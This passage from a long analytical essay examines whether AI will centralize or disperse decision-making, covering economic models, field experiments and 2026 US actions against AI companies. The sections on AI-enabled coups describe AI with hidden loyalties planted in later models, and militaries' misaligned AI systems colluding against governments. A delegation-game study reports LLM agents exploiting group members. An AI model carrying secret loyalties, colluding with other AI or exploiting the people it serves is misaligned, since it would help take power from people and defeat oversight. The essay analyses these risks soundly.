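The two company histories are good evidence that central management can replace local judgement once it has the data, but they come from a business that suits central control unusually well. Cookie shops are much alike, and the till records most of what headquarters wants to know. The chains' market shares are weaker evidence, because a huge chain can still let its managers choose the stock, and chains may have grown for reasons that have little to do with information. Most of this growth also came before AI systems could do much office work.

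Brynjolfsson and Hitzig discuss several forces that could keep decisions local. Some knowledge is hard to record, such as a customer's expression, and rare situations leave little data to learn from. Distance matters too, since a rover on Mars can't wait several minutes for each instruction. Laws may require human oversight, and people may prefer a human judge or pilot. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect such cases to make up a shrinking share of the economy, though the decline may not be steady, because people on the spot may do better in turbulent periods. That exception could be important because people most need a safeguard in a crisis.

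### Knowledge can also move outward

Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that AI can also decentralize decisions in the café example. In a real franchise, the local routines are often already in the manual, while headquarters has hard-won expertise in marketing and managing suppliers. If AI can copy a café manager's knowledge, it can also copy that expertise, so a restaurant owner with good AI could forecast demand and plan stock without joining a chain.

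In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's terms, this raises α. With ten cafés and enough capacity to process them all, increasing α from 0.2 to 0.8 raises the threshold for central ownership from 1.24 to 1.98. They accept that headquarters' knowledge may spread outward, but still expect centralization where λ is high and α is low. The disagreement is largely about whether α will stay low, and their model can't settle that because α is one of its assumptions.

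Goldfarb also doubts that coordination requires common ownership. Amazon's marketplace and Shopify give small sellers shared payment and delivery systems but let each seller decide what to sell. This does disperse decision-making, but the sellers may depend heavily on one company for everything else, much as the Californian cities all bought their patrols from one county.

### Newer evidence on firm size and local autonomy

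So far, large firms use AI more than small ones. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux et al., 2026) found that 18% of American firms were using it between November 2025 and January 2026. Weighting firms by the number of people they employ raises the figure to 32%. According to Indeed Hiring Lab, 11.1% of the largest third of firms mentioned AI in job advertisements in 2025, compared with 1.3% of the smallest third. That probably exaggerates the gap, because Hiring Lab ranks firms by how many advertisements they post, and firms that post more have more chances to mention AI.

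Large firms may not keep an early lead from AI. Firooz, Leduc and Liu (2026), in *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?*, model an economy in which large firms that use AI gain market share while AI is rare and lose some of it to smaller newcomers once AI is common. Using realistic values, they predict that industries are likely to become less concentrated as AI use rises from its current level.

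Some evidence also suggests that AI helps people start businesses. *AI as "Co-founder"* (2025) compared small areas of China that were more and less exposed to AI, before and after the release of ChatGPT. It attributes about 410,000 new firms over two years to generative AI, or 6% of all firms founded in that time. More small firms and fewer large ones entered the market. The estimate assumes that both kinds of area would have followed similar trends without generative AI, which is hard to be sure of just after a pandemic.

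These figures don't show who makes the decisions inside a firm. A country could gain a million small firms whose owners all follow the advice of the same software. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) draws on an older distinction between formal and real authority. Formal authority is the right to decide, and a manager can keep it after losing real authority, which depends on having the information and practical ability to shape the decision.

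Research on AI and local autonomy is still mostly theoretical. *Artificial Intelligence and Job Design* (2026) proposes that effective central AI systems will reduce autonomy in most jobs, except for the people who manage the AI, but does not measure this. *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026) argues that AI flattens a hierarchy only if the firm redistributes authority. It suggests looking at whether the AI's output goes to the worker doing the job or to that worker's supervisor, and whether the worker may act on it. These would be much better measures of local control than firm size. Bonney and colleagues found workers using AI in firms that had not formally adopted it, so workers start at least some of the spread of AI themselves.

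### A simulated planner against simulated markets

In June 2026, a computer experiment appeared to show central planning decisively outperforming markets. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) compared a planner with two markets in invented economies of 150 industries. The planner receives a slightly inaccurate estimate of demand, calculates how much each industry should produce, and puts essential goods first. In the basic market, 140 firms adjust to prices over ten rounds. The enhanced market has smoother prices and more back-up supply. A separate part of the program adds up eleven kinds of loss, including unmet demand, inequality, corruption and violations of rights.

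Across the ten main economies, the average loss was 0.10 for the planner, 0.27 for the enhanced market and 0.31 for the basic market. The planner also had the lowest loss in five more economies, under every weighting of the losses that the program tested. In a simulated fuel shortage, the planner left about 8% of essential demand unmet, compared with 78% for the basic market.

Fernández Salguero warns that these results don't establish that planning is better, because the design favours the planner. The program assigned firms to industries at random, which left 61 of the 150 industries (41%) without a firm in a typical economy, and no firm could move in to fill the gap. The planner set a target for every industry and had an explicit rule for protecting essential goods, whereas the markets had no rationing or emergency procurement. The program also fixed the planner's rights violations at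 zero, so no test could have detected abuse by the planner.

The simulation also mishandles the materials that industries use up. If making steel consumes a tenth of all steel, a planner who wants to deliver 90 tonnes has to produce 100. The simulated planner accounts for this, but the scoring then counts all 100 tonnes as available to customers. The firms ignore the calculation, so they and the planner are not really working in the same economy. This may sometimes help the firms, since they can produce goods without buying any inputs.

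The experiment does support Lange on one point. The program solved a system of 2,600 industries in under a hundredth of a second, so the arithmetic of a static plan is no longer much of an obstacle. Hayek's problem hardly arises in the experiment, because the program supplies the planner with nearly all the facts about capacity, technology and local conditions.

Despite its title, the study doesn't test polycentric planning either. Its regions have no budgets, make no decisions and can't appeal against the planner's targets. Fernández Salguero suggests that in a proper test, regional bodies would have their own information and powers, and a central body would coordinate exchanges between them.

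### Satellite alerts in the Peruvian Amazon

A field experiment in Peru shows how better central information can support local decisions instead of replacing them. Satellites can detect forest clearing quickly, but the alerts rarely reached people nearby in time to stop it. Slough, Kopas and Urpelainen (2021), in *Satellite-based deforestation alerts with training and incentives for patrolling facilitate community monitoring*, studied a programme that sent the alerts to Indigenous communities. The experiment was one of six coordinated trials of community monitoring.

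The organizers drew lots to choose 39 of 76 communities for the programme, and 36 took part. Each community picked three residents, who received training, a smartphone map and monthly alerts from a national satellite platform. The programme paid them to patrol once a month. Each community decided for itself whether to confront whoever was clearing the forest or ask the state to intervene.

In the first year, the communities chosen for the programme each lost an estimated 8.4 hectares less tree cover than the comparison communities. The 95% confidence interval runs from 19.4 hectares less to 2.6 hectares more, so the programme may have had no effect. In the second year, the estimated difference fell to 3.3 hectares, with similar uncertainty. A separate state campaign against coca growing may have narrowed the gap by reducing clearing in some of the comparison communities.

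The World Resources Institute's *Global Forest Watch Helps Indigenous Peoples Reduce Deforestation* reports the first-year result as a 52% decline in deforestation. That figure is actually the estimated difference from the comparison communities, with the same wide margin of error. The pooled result of the six trials is more certain, but the other five trials did not all involve satellites. The Peruvian trial also cannot separate the effect of the alerts from that of the training and pay.

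Still, the patrol records suggest that central and local knowledge worked well together. The monitors reported more clearing per kilometre walked as the year went on, probably because they were learning where to look. They could also find clearings too small for the satellites to detect, which a central office relying only on the same images would have missed.

The programme also changed who held authority within the communities. The share of residents who named the monitors as responsible for the forest rose by 22.5 percentage points, and people became less willing to contribute to patrols themselves. Slough and colleagues compare the monitors to bureaucrats. The change may have been an improvement, since unpaid patrols suffer when everyone leaves the work to others, but three paid people now did much of what the community had previously done together.

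Brazil used similar technology to strengthen the state. *Lessons from the historical dynamics of environmental law enforcement* describes how officials used satellite data to plan inspections and how the national space institute added a near-real-time system in 2004. Notices of fines rose by 36% and the average deforestation rate was 18% lower than in 2000–03, though funding and staffing also increased. The same kind of information can help national inspectors or village patrols, depending on who receives it and who has authority to act.

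### What better information can and can't replace

Better central information directly weakens two reasons for local control: that the centre doesn't know local conditions, and that it couldn't process the facts if it had them. An organization can test whether its local managers still know something useful that its AI lacks. Whenever a manager wants to overrule the AI's recommendation, it can toss a coin to decide which choice to follow, and later compare the results. If the managers' choices do no better, their knowledge is adding little to that decision. (This would be a reckless way to decide whether to clear a forest, but it would work for ordering stock or scheduling repairs.)

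Such a test measures what managers know while they still have some power, and they may stop learning once they lose it. *From Automation to Augmentation* cites research showing that an employer may sensibly refuse to delegate to a more accurate AI, because staff who no longer decide have less reason to develop their judgement. Suppose forest wardens decide correctly 80% of the time and an AI trained partly on their reports does so 85% of the time. If the AI takes over, the wardens stop walking the forest. As conditions change, the AI's information becomes outdated and its accuracy falls to 75%, so the centre would have done better to leave the decisions with the wardens. Sensors could prevent this if they recorded everything that mattered, so the problem is most serious where people have to go out and discover things.

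Honest reporting is a separate problem, because people often gain by misleading whoever allocates resources. Say a ministry has 100 units of water for ten villages that each need 12, and divides it in proportion to their requests. If all are honest, each gets 10. If one village asks for 24, it gets about 18 and the others get about 9. Once every village doubles its request, each gets 10 again, and the ministry can no longer tell from the requests how much water each village needs.

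The planning benchmark tried to deal with this by fining villages or firms whose reports differed from an audit, which made lying unprofitable on average. But the experiment assumed that nobody could corrupt the audit, and it made everyone exaggerate at the same time, which cancels out much of the gain from lying. AI can help a great deal when the facts are visible from outside, such as how much forest has gone or how much water a canal carries. It helps less in finding out how badly a village needs the water if the village has a reason to exaggerate. Local people also need a way to check information that the centre controls, as the Peruvian monitors could by walking to the site of an alert.

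Information also can't settle a disagreement about goals. Suppose an AI correctly predicts two villages' harvests under two plans for sharing a river. Under one plan, the upstream village harvests 90 units and the downstream village harvests 50. Under the other, each harvests 65. The first plan produces more in total and the second is more equal, and no further data will show which is right. Local control helps with this only when the places that disagree can each carry out their own plan. Two villages on one river can't, and neither can people who disagree within a single village.

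Of the reasons to keep local decision-makers, accountability is the one that better information does least to replace. Writing in the Khaleej Times, the economist Daron Acemoglu argues that Stalin had enough information to avoid the famine that killed five million Ukrainians in the early 1930s, but used that information to extract as much grain as possible. A better forecast would have made the policy more efficient at doing harm. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig likewise write that whether centralization is politically dangerous depends mainly on how accountable the people with power are.

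It therefore helps to separate central forecasts from central orders. A ministry could run one excellent model of a river basin and send its predictions to every village, but let each village refuse the recommended planting date unless refusing would harm its neighbours. This would capture much of the gain from better information, while villagers would still have reasons to keep learning about their own fields and could still say no if the ministry began using the model against them.

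## Tracing how AI could bring many centres under one

Central control can spread even where it works no better than local control. In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's café model, everyone agrees at the start on who will own what. A centre could take control without that agreement if AI let it operate without other people's help, outgrow its rivals, or join forces with the body best placed to stop it.

Power is unequal today, but no single group is close to holding all of it. According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections, yet no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns as much as 1%. Anyone who predicts that a few people will end up in charge has to explain how that would happen from this starting point.

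### Rulers who can do without soldiers and officials

Even dictators depend on other people, as Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar point out in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Soldiers have to fight, civil servants have to carry out policy, and workers have to keep the economy going. Any of them can refuse, which gives them some power even in countries where they can't vote.

Suppose a president orders the army to shut down parliament, and the plan needs ten commanders, each with a 90% chance of obeying. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten obey is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Replacing eight of them with AI systems that always obey raises it to 81%. Real commanders watch one another, so a few early refusals, or a few early shows of support, can set off many more of the same. But a human chain of command can still work a little like Sah and Stiglitz's hierarchy, with commanders as the evaluators,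 and replacing them with obedient AI removes those evaluators.

Davidson and colleagues call such systems "singularly loyal". They expect armies to be cautious about fully autonomous weapons, but think competition between countries could rush their adoption. A ruler might not need robot soldiers, because loyal AI in the civil service could run surveillance, censorship and propaganda. Strikes would achieve little if AI could do the strikers' jobs. The ruler could later replace the coup's supporters too, so supporting it would help remove their own protection.

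AI could also have a secret loyalty. The head of an AI company who had already replaced most of the staff with loyal AI could tell those systems to build such a loyalty into the next generation. Military robots from that generation might pass every security test, then carry out a coup once the army had deployed them. A few compromised systems would be enough, because developers could derive a whole AI workforce from them.

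A third danger is exclusive access. If a few officials or executives have AI that surpasses the best human experts in weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, they can use it to build up their power before anyone else has anything similar.

Nobody has yet staged a coup like this, so the argument relies on how rulers have depended on people in the past and on a forecast of what AI will be able to do. A would-be dictator would also need AI that is actually loyal, which today's alignment methods can't guarantee to anyone. Whether better methods would help or prevent a coup depends largely on who decides what the AI will refuse to do. An AI army that always refused unlawful orders would restrain the president in the example far better than ten commanders who each obey 90% of the time.

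### States that stop depending on their citizens

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose their influence without anybody seizing power. In their view, economies, states and cultures have served human interests largely because they needed people to take part. As AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute, that need goes away, and so does much of the pressure to treat people well.

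AI could weaken a government's reason to protect wages by changing where its tax revenue comes from. Suppose a government raises 80 units from wages and 20 from the profits of AI companies. A policy that cuts wages by 10% and raises those profits by 2% would lose it 8 units and gain it 0.4, so it has a strong reason to reject the policy. Now suppose AI has taken over most work, and the government raises 10 units from wages and 90 from AI profits. The same policy would cost it 1 unit and bring in 1.8. Even if its officials are no greedier than before, the government would now gain revenue from a policy that makes citizens poorer.

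Oil-rich autocracies are the usual precedent for governments that don't need their people's taxes. They are an imperfect guide, because Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. But the Norwegian state still needed its people as soldiers, officials and workers, and AI might remove those needs too.

Having many centres doesn't prevent this kind of loss, and competition between them could speed it up. If one city replaces its planning staff with AI and approves new factories in a day, investors may avoid the city next door until it does the same. Kulveit and colleagues expect organizations that resist such pressure to eventually lose out to those that give in. They also think the pressures reinforce one another, since companies that profit from replacing workers can use some of the money to influence politics and public opinion.

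This process need not reduce the number of governments. Fifty governments could all stop depending on their residents and still be independent of one another. They would meet the 1961 definition of a polycentric system, but their residents would have lost much of the protection such a system was supposed to provide.

### Checks built for human speed

Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups* and works at the research group Forethought, combines deliberate and gradual loss of power in one account. Hadshar told the interviewer Zershaaneh Qureshi in December 2025 that checks and balances had evolved over centuries "to work at human speeds and human capability levels". They may not work for organizations with huge AI workforces. For instance, if AI let a company work ten times as fast, it would do what used to be ten months of work during a 30-day government review.

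Hadshar describes three dynamics that make one another worse. Some people deliberately grab power, most people lose the bargaining power that comes from having labour to sell, and it becomes harder to work out what is going on. Events move so fast that people need AI to filter the news, and the filters may be biased. Hadshar worries more about this affecting journalists and supreme court judges than the general public, because a few of them can do a lot to expose or block an abuse.

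In Hadshar's illustration, an American election might look much the same from outside. Small groups within the parties still choose the candidates, but they rely increasingly on AI from big technology companies, which favours candidates who approve of those companies. Nobody has a job, so the election is decided by who offers the best state handouts. A small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment, and voters mostly accept this because they are getting richer.

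Hadshar gives several reasons why people might not join together to stop this, even though nearly everyone would lose from it, including many of today's elites. They might be too slow, fail to notice in time, or be busy with a war or mass unemployment. Elites could also become so rich from their investments that they lose interest in resisting. That last reason is weaker if the elites think ahead, because a rich person who gives up all influence in return for money has no way to make the new rulers keep their side of the bargain, much as nobody could make Hobbes's sovereign keep a promise.

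Hadshar's scenario is an illustration and doesn't show how likely such an outcome is. Its most important premise is that AI will eventually do most or all human work. Hadshar said that extreme concentration of power wouldn't have been much of a worry if AI had stopped improving in late 2025.

### How a small lead could grow

In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) put the leading AI companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, within a few months of one another as of June 2026 and called ChatGPT and Claude fairly interchangeable. Cotra warns that the situation would be very precarious in an "intelligence explosion", when AI improves AI faster and faster.

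A small lead in AI could become a large one if AI starts doing the research itself. Suppose two companies have AI that doubles in capability every year, on some invented scale, and one company is six months ahead. Its AI is about 1.4 times as capable as its rival's. Now suppose that once AI reaches a certain level, it can do the research itself and progress becomes ten times as fast. The leader reaches that level six months before its rival and makes five years' worth of ordinary progress in that time, so its AI is 2⁵ = 32 times as capable when the rival gets there. The rival then speeds up too, but it stays behind by the same factor.

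If the rival gets better at copying and cuts the delay from six months to one, the leader is only about 1.8 times ahead, even at the faster pace. The size of the lead therefore depends on whether delays get shorter as research speeds up. The small delays of recent years don't show that the lead will stay small, because a delay of the same length matters much more when everything is moving ten times as fast.

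AI could also make it easier to turn money into power. Hadshar points out that today a billionaire who wants more work done has to find people with the right skills who are willing to do it, and large organizations are hard to run. With AI, the billionaire could buy more computing power and run more copies of the AI. The time it takes to make chips would limit this, but workers take far longer to raise and train.

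Growth alone would usually give other people some warning. A company with 0.5% of the world's income that grew by 50% a year, while everything else grew by 3%, would take about 14 years to reach half. If it doubled every year, it would take about eight. Governments would have many chances to tax it, regulate it or break it up, if they were still willing and able.

### Who controls frontier models and chips

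Some parts of the AI industry are already very concentrated. Frey (2025), in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise*, reports that Nvidia supplied about 92% of the specialized chips used to train large language models, and that the Microsoft-OpenAI alliance had about 70% of the commercial market for such models. Daly (2026), in *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control*, cites Stanford University's finding that industry produced more than 90% of notable AI models in 2025.

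These numbers measure different things. Stanford's figure shows that few leading models come from universities or governments, but it would be just as high if a thousand small companies had built them. A market where one company has 70% of sales is concentrated by most standards, but that share didn't give OpenAI a lasting technical lead, since Cotra put three companies nearly level the following year. The market for models may also have changed a lot since Frey wrote.

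Nvidia's share is more worrying, because a company that can't get chips can't easily train a rival model. *The Commanding Heights* (Manidis and Roberts, 2026) argues that new frontier models turn into commodities within months, while the most lasting wealth goes to whoever holds the positions that AI must pass through to be useful. Its historical comparisons include the railway fortunes that went to people who never built a locomotive. If this is right, counting AI companies could be misleading, because a supplier that ten rivals all need has power over all ten.

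### When a government and a company combine

An AI company that wanted to take over a country would first have to deal with that country's government. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers a private company less likely to dominate the world than a government or international project, because its home government has much more hard power and can monitor it. A head of government may in turn depend on a company to supply the AI.

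If a company and a head of government work together, each removes the other's main obstacle. Suppose a company's plan to seize power would have a 20% chance of success if its government did nothing, but the government would notice and stop it nine times out of ten. The plan then has a 2% chance of success. If the head of government joins the plot and can keep the rest of the state from acting, the chance returns to 20%. Courts, legislators and rival companies might still stop it, so the danger depends on how much of the state one leader can control.

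*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), which appeared in Forethought's newsletter in November, tries to put numbers on these possibilities. It gives a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future. More than half of that risk involves a head of government. The two largest routes are:

- **An autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI.** It has to catch up with them first and then stay ahead while they try to respond.
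- **A democratic leader teams up with a leading AI company.** The partners have to get past the other institutions that limit what an elected leader can do.

Routes led by the head of an AI company add up to only about 8%, mainly because such a company would have to get past its own government.

The 23% estimate assumes that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) arrives this century and that AI reliably does what the people controlling it intend. Someone who gives the first assumption a 60% chance, and the second a 50% chance if the first holds, would get 0.6 × 0.5 × 23%, or about 7%, from scenarios where both hold. A takeover by AI itself is a separate risk. The definition also excludes rule by a few hundred people, which many would also consider a disaster.

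The figures rest almost entirely on judgement. The essay describes its ranges as wide, and as a mixture of gut estimates and a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. Models like this can magnify small disagreements. A route with four steps has a 24% chance if each step has a 70% chance, but only a 6% chance if each step has a 50% chance. The ranking of the routes is therefore more useful than the total, and it rests largely on the fact that governments, unlike companies, have armies.

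The American government and AI companies are showing early signs of cooperation. On September 29, 2026, executives of the largest companies and President Trump signed a "morally binding" commitment on AI safety. Görgen (2026), in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, complains that it leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose penalties. That same week, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed websites of two US government bodies, including the Commerce Department. The weak pledge shows that a government can choose not to use its power over companies even when it has a recent reason to, but it isn't evidence that anyone intends to seize power.

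### The models Washington withdrew

A few months earlier, the same government had used that power forcefully. On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an executive order on frontier AI. According to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, the order told security agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities and to design a framework under which developers could volunteer unreleased models for assessment. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) notes that the government's review could last up to 30 days and that the order expressly created no licensing requirement.

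Ten days later, the U.S. government directed Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) calls this the government's most significant step yet to restrict access to advanced AI. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees, so the company switched both models off for every customer. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, as Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) reports, and Anthropic said it would start restoring access the next day.

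The two sides disagree about why it happened. Anthropic said the directive didn't specify any security concern and called the matter a misunderstanding. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official told Fox Business the company had responded recklessly to vulnerabilities. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* mentions a dispute over a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. A commentator in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic for insisting on limits to the military use of its models. Some critics blamed the company itself. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who blamed "ridiculous fear mongering" by Anthropic's chief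 executive, Dario Amodei.

The directive clearly worked as a check on a company. A government body stopped a product within hours, and Anthropic complied while objecting in public. This is good evidence for the low probability that nonplus gives to a takeover by a company alone, at least with mid-2026 AI. Anthropic also accepted the principle, since Amodei had argued that month that the government should have the power to block dangerous models after an outside assessment, with protection against political favouritism.

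The directive didn't provide that protection. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein called it a "standardless export letter based on contested technical facts and personality conflicts". No published rule told other companies how to avoid the same treatment, and the controls ended when the department that imposed them changed its mind. Judges could still restrain the government, and Anthropic was already fighting a separate Pentagon blacklisting in court, but lawsuits are slow compared with an 18-day ban. People outside the country had even less say. Just Security points out that the directive also made Anthropic cut off allied governments, though Washington insists that no supplier should be able to do that to the United States.

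The government was soon deciding who could use another company's models too. On June 26, OpenAI confirmed that it would initially release GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of users vetted by the federal government. According to RANE (2026), the company agreed to this under pressure from the administration and said such a process shouldn't become the long-term default. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes the framework as voluntary in name only. The administration reportedly finished the framework in August but didn't publish it. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed basic uncertainties, including which models the framework covered.

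The episode therefore shows both a working check on companies and a new central gatekeeper. A single body that can block releases without giving reasons may stop a dangerous model, but it can also favour companies that please it. The Cato Institute (2026) expects any system of advance approval to be used for such favouritism. Four days before the directive, Heath (2026) warned in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* that the executive order relied on broad executive discretion and was intended to bypass ordinary rulemaking and accountability.

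According to RUSI, the framework also lets the government, as gatekeeper, preview models before any other trusted partner, at a classified threshold. This may be sensible for finding security flaws, but it gives a few officials a period of exclusive access, one of the three dangers that Davidson and colleagues identified. A 30-day preview would matter little if AI improved slowly, but if AI improved at ten times the normal pace, it would be equivalent to a ten-month lead at the normal pace.

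### Whether political control would weaken itself

Frey argues that centralized control stifles the innovation AI depends on. Central planners can improve a known technology, but they do badly when nobody knows which approach will work. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite and then fell behind in computing, where its planned science city, Zelenograd, couldn't match the many competing firms of Silicon Valley. Japan's car workers were 17% more productive than America's by 1980, and about two-thirds of Japanese research and development went into improving processes. When the most important advances moved to software, Japan stalled. The United States did better partly because antitrust cases had opened markets that IBM and AT&T dominated.

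Frey sees China making the same mistake today by directing licences, credit and contracts to politically reliable firms. Provincial officials experiment less and chase crude targets such as the number of patents, which produces many patents of little value. Frey considers DeepSeek an example of the more innovative firms that remain vulnerable because they lack strong political connections.

The history fits the argument, but Frey's cases come from a handful of countries that differ in many other ways. Frey also doubted that making language models bigger would bring breakthroughs, citing a score of about 5% on a reasoning test, but models have since settled famous problems in mathematics. That doesn't refute the broader point, since the companies behind those results were competing hard with one another. A harder problem for the argument is that Soviet planners relied on human researchers,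 whom they could frighten or misdirect. A ruler with AI researchers could have them try a thousand approaches at once without giving any person the freedom to disagree.

Even if Frey is right, stagnation weakens a centre only when it has rivals. Soviet weakness in computing mattered because the United States was pulling ahead. RANE warned that Washington's restrictions could help Chinese competitors sell their models abroad, which gave the government a reason not to keep the restrictions for long. A group that controlled the whole world would have no competitors to give it such a reason. It could stay in power for centuries while technology barely advanced, and the stagnation Frey describes would then be one of the harms of its rule rather than a way to end it.

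### The sceptics' case

Sceptics can point out that AI capability has so far spread quickly. Cotra's close race between three companies and Manidis and Roberts's claim about commodities support this, as does the fact that open-weight models were only some months behind the best. Khawam (2026) observes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that a developer loses control of a model's weights once it publishes them. The American government may find it hard to stop capability from spreading this way, because Supreme Court rulings have left it little room to regulate such models, according to *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026).

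This is a strong argument against a monopoly on the models, but copying a model doesn't copy the computers that run it. If one group can run a million copies and another can run a thousand, the first has a workforce a thousand times larger, even though their AI is equally clever. Diffusion also can't help much if the leading developers keep their best systems for internal use.

After June 2026, the sceptics' best-supported point is that governments have power over companies. This makes a corporate takeover look much less likely, but it leaves open the two routes that worry nonplus most, because in both the state's power is on the side of a head of government. A voter who fears concentrated power should therefore care more about who can overrule the government when it overrules an AI company than about whether the government can overrule the company at all.

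Rivalry between states is the remaining defence. A country that tried to rule the world would face others with nuclear weapons and AI, and they would have strong reason to resist before it got too far ahead. But rivalry protects a country less well from its own rulers than from foreign ones, and it encourages states to rush military AI into use, which could make a coup easier. Cotra describes another possible failure, in which the American and Chinese militaries both come to depend on misaligned AI and the two sets of systems cooperate against both governments, even though the systems' goals may differ.

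## Testing whether separate centres still check one another

Fifty cities can each have their own mayor, budget and laws and still protect their residents badly, if people can't realistically leave a city that mistreats them or if all fifty would make the same mistake. An arrangement that looks dispersed therefore needs to pass two tests. The exit test requires that people can leave a bad centre and that the centre is worse off when they do. The independence test requires that the centres tend to make different mistakes, so that one can notice or refuse what another has got wrong.

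### When the threat to leave works

Elinor Ostrom credited the results of small police departments partly to residents who could move away and cities that could drop a bad contractor. *The Delegation Dilemma* (Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis, 2026) models when the threat of leaving restrains a leader. Larger groups save their members money, but each member matters less to the leader.

In the game, each group takes a fixed loss of 1 per round and splits it equally, so a member of a group of *m* loses 1/*m* and someone who stays alone loses the whole 1. Everyone in a group except the leader also loses 0.6 a round by giving up control. A group of two saves each member only 0.5, which is less than 0.6. A group of three saves 0.67, so three is the smallest size worth joining.

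The leader can exploit a member by taking 0.4 from them every round. Members cannot leave for five rounds, after which the victim leaves for good. The game has a 99% chance of continuing after each round, so the leader can expect to gain 0.4 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + 0.99³ + 0.99⁴), or about 1.96.

Once the victim is gone, the leader's share of the fixed cost rises from 1/*m* to 1/(*m* − 1), an increase of 1/(*m*(*m* − 1)) per round. At the start of the lock-in, the leader can expect about 95.1 rounds of play after it ends (0.99⁵/0.01). In a group of seven, the leader's expected loss is 95.1/42, or 2.26, and exploitation leaves it worse off. In a group of eight, the loss falls to 1.70, and exploitation leaves the leader better off. In a group of 30, the loss is 0.11.

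Therefore, only groups of three to seven members are both worth joining and accountable, meaning that the threat of members leaving deters the leader from exploiting them. Thirty people would divide into 5 to 10 such groups. One group of 30 would save the most money, but its leader could exploit members with almost no penalty.

More generally, exit deters the leader if

α × δᴸ × κ/(*m*(*m* − 1)) ≥ *d* × (1 − δᴸ).

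Here κ is the fixed cost, *d* is what the leader takes each round, δ is the chance that the game continues, *L* is the number of locked-in rounds, and α is the chance that the victim detects the exploitation and leaves. In the example, α was 1.

A longer lock-in or poor detection can leave no workable group size. If the lock-in lasts 50 rounds, the leader of a group of three expects to gain 15.8 from exploiting a member and lose 10.1. If the lock-in stays at five rounds but victims notice and leave only one time in ten, the leader of a group of three expects to gain 1.96 and lose 1.6. In both cases, exit could restrain the leader only in a group of two, which is too small to be worth joining. With the other values unchanged, no workable size remains once the lock-in reaches 35 rounds or the chance of detection and exit falls below about one in eight.

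AI could move these numbers in either direction. A city that rebuilds its offices around one company's system may need years to switch, and its residents may find it hard to tell whether the system is treating them unfairly. But AI can also help people spot abuse, and rules that make rival systems work together would shorten the time needed to switch.

The formula assumes that only the victim leaves, so it doesn't show that every large group must be abusive. If the leader of a group of 30 exploited all 29 others and they left together for good, the leader would gain about 57 and lose about 92. Members who can share information and act together can therefore restrain a much larger centre than members who leave one at a time. Courts, auditors and the leader's concern for reputation can also help.

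### AI agents playing the same game

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues ran the game ten times to see what AI agents would do under these rules. Each run had 30 agents, all using OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, and lasted 20 periods of five rounds. Five runs began with one leader in charge of all the others, and five began with every agent independent. Exploited members always had to leave at the end of a period, but the rules might let them return later, and leaders could recruit other agents in the meantime.

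The agents never settled into stable groups. Some groups grew to as many as 14 members, then broke up and formed again. The researchers called a period polycentric if at least two groups had between three and seven members, and 117 of the 200 periods qualified. Because this definition depends only on group sizes, a period could count as polycentric even if every leader was exploiting members. After the first period, leaders exploited the average member in 42% of rounds in runs that began with independent agents, and in 53% in runs that began with a single leader.

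Leaders also took 92% of what the groups saved in the runs with an independent start and 104% in the others. A share above 100% means that the ordinary members, taken together, would have done better alone.

Exit worked badly even though every victim left, largely because leaders could replace the members they lost. If a newcomer fills each gap after five rounds, the leader's loss from exploiting a member in a group of three drops from about 16 to 0.8, well below the gain of 1.96.

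The researchers also gave a larger model, GPT-6 Sol, the same 1,988 decisions about whether to exploit somebody new. Sol chose to do so in 42% of them and Luna in 32%, although both were almost always willing to lead. Where only Sol chose exploitation, its written explanations dwelt on members who would stay or newcomers who would replace the victims, while Luna's dwelt on higher costs later. (Such explanations don't always reveal why a model made a choice.)

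The game is too simple to show how large any real institution should be. Its fixed cost doesn't grow with the group, and a leader can take only a set amount, whereas a real one might also make leaving harder. The prompts told every agent to maximize its own payoff, so the rates of exploitation are weak evidence of how agents with other instructions would behave. Members also couldn't tell one another how a leader had treated them, which ruled out much of the effect of a bad reputation. Long lock-ins, poor detection and easy replacement all weakened the threat to leave in the game, and the direction of these effects probably carries over to real institutions.

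In each run, one model controlled every leader. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues therefore distinguish a dispersed structure from diverse behaviour, since many leaders can all respond to a situation in the same way. They did not measure whether leaders running on Luna made mistakes at the same time.

### The effective number of centres

Suppose 50 agencies each estimate how dangerous a new pesticide is, and the country acts on the average. Averaging will cancel out most of their errors if those errors are independent. But if the agencies all consult similar AI models, they may err in the same direction, and averaging won't correct that.

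A formula that the statistician Leslie Kish developed for surveys gives the effective number of centres:

*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

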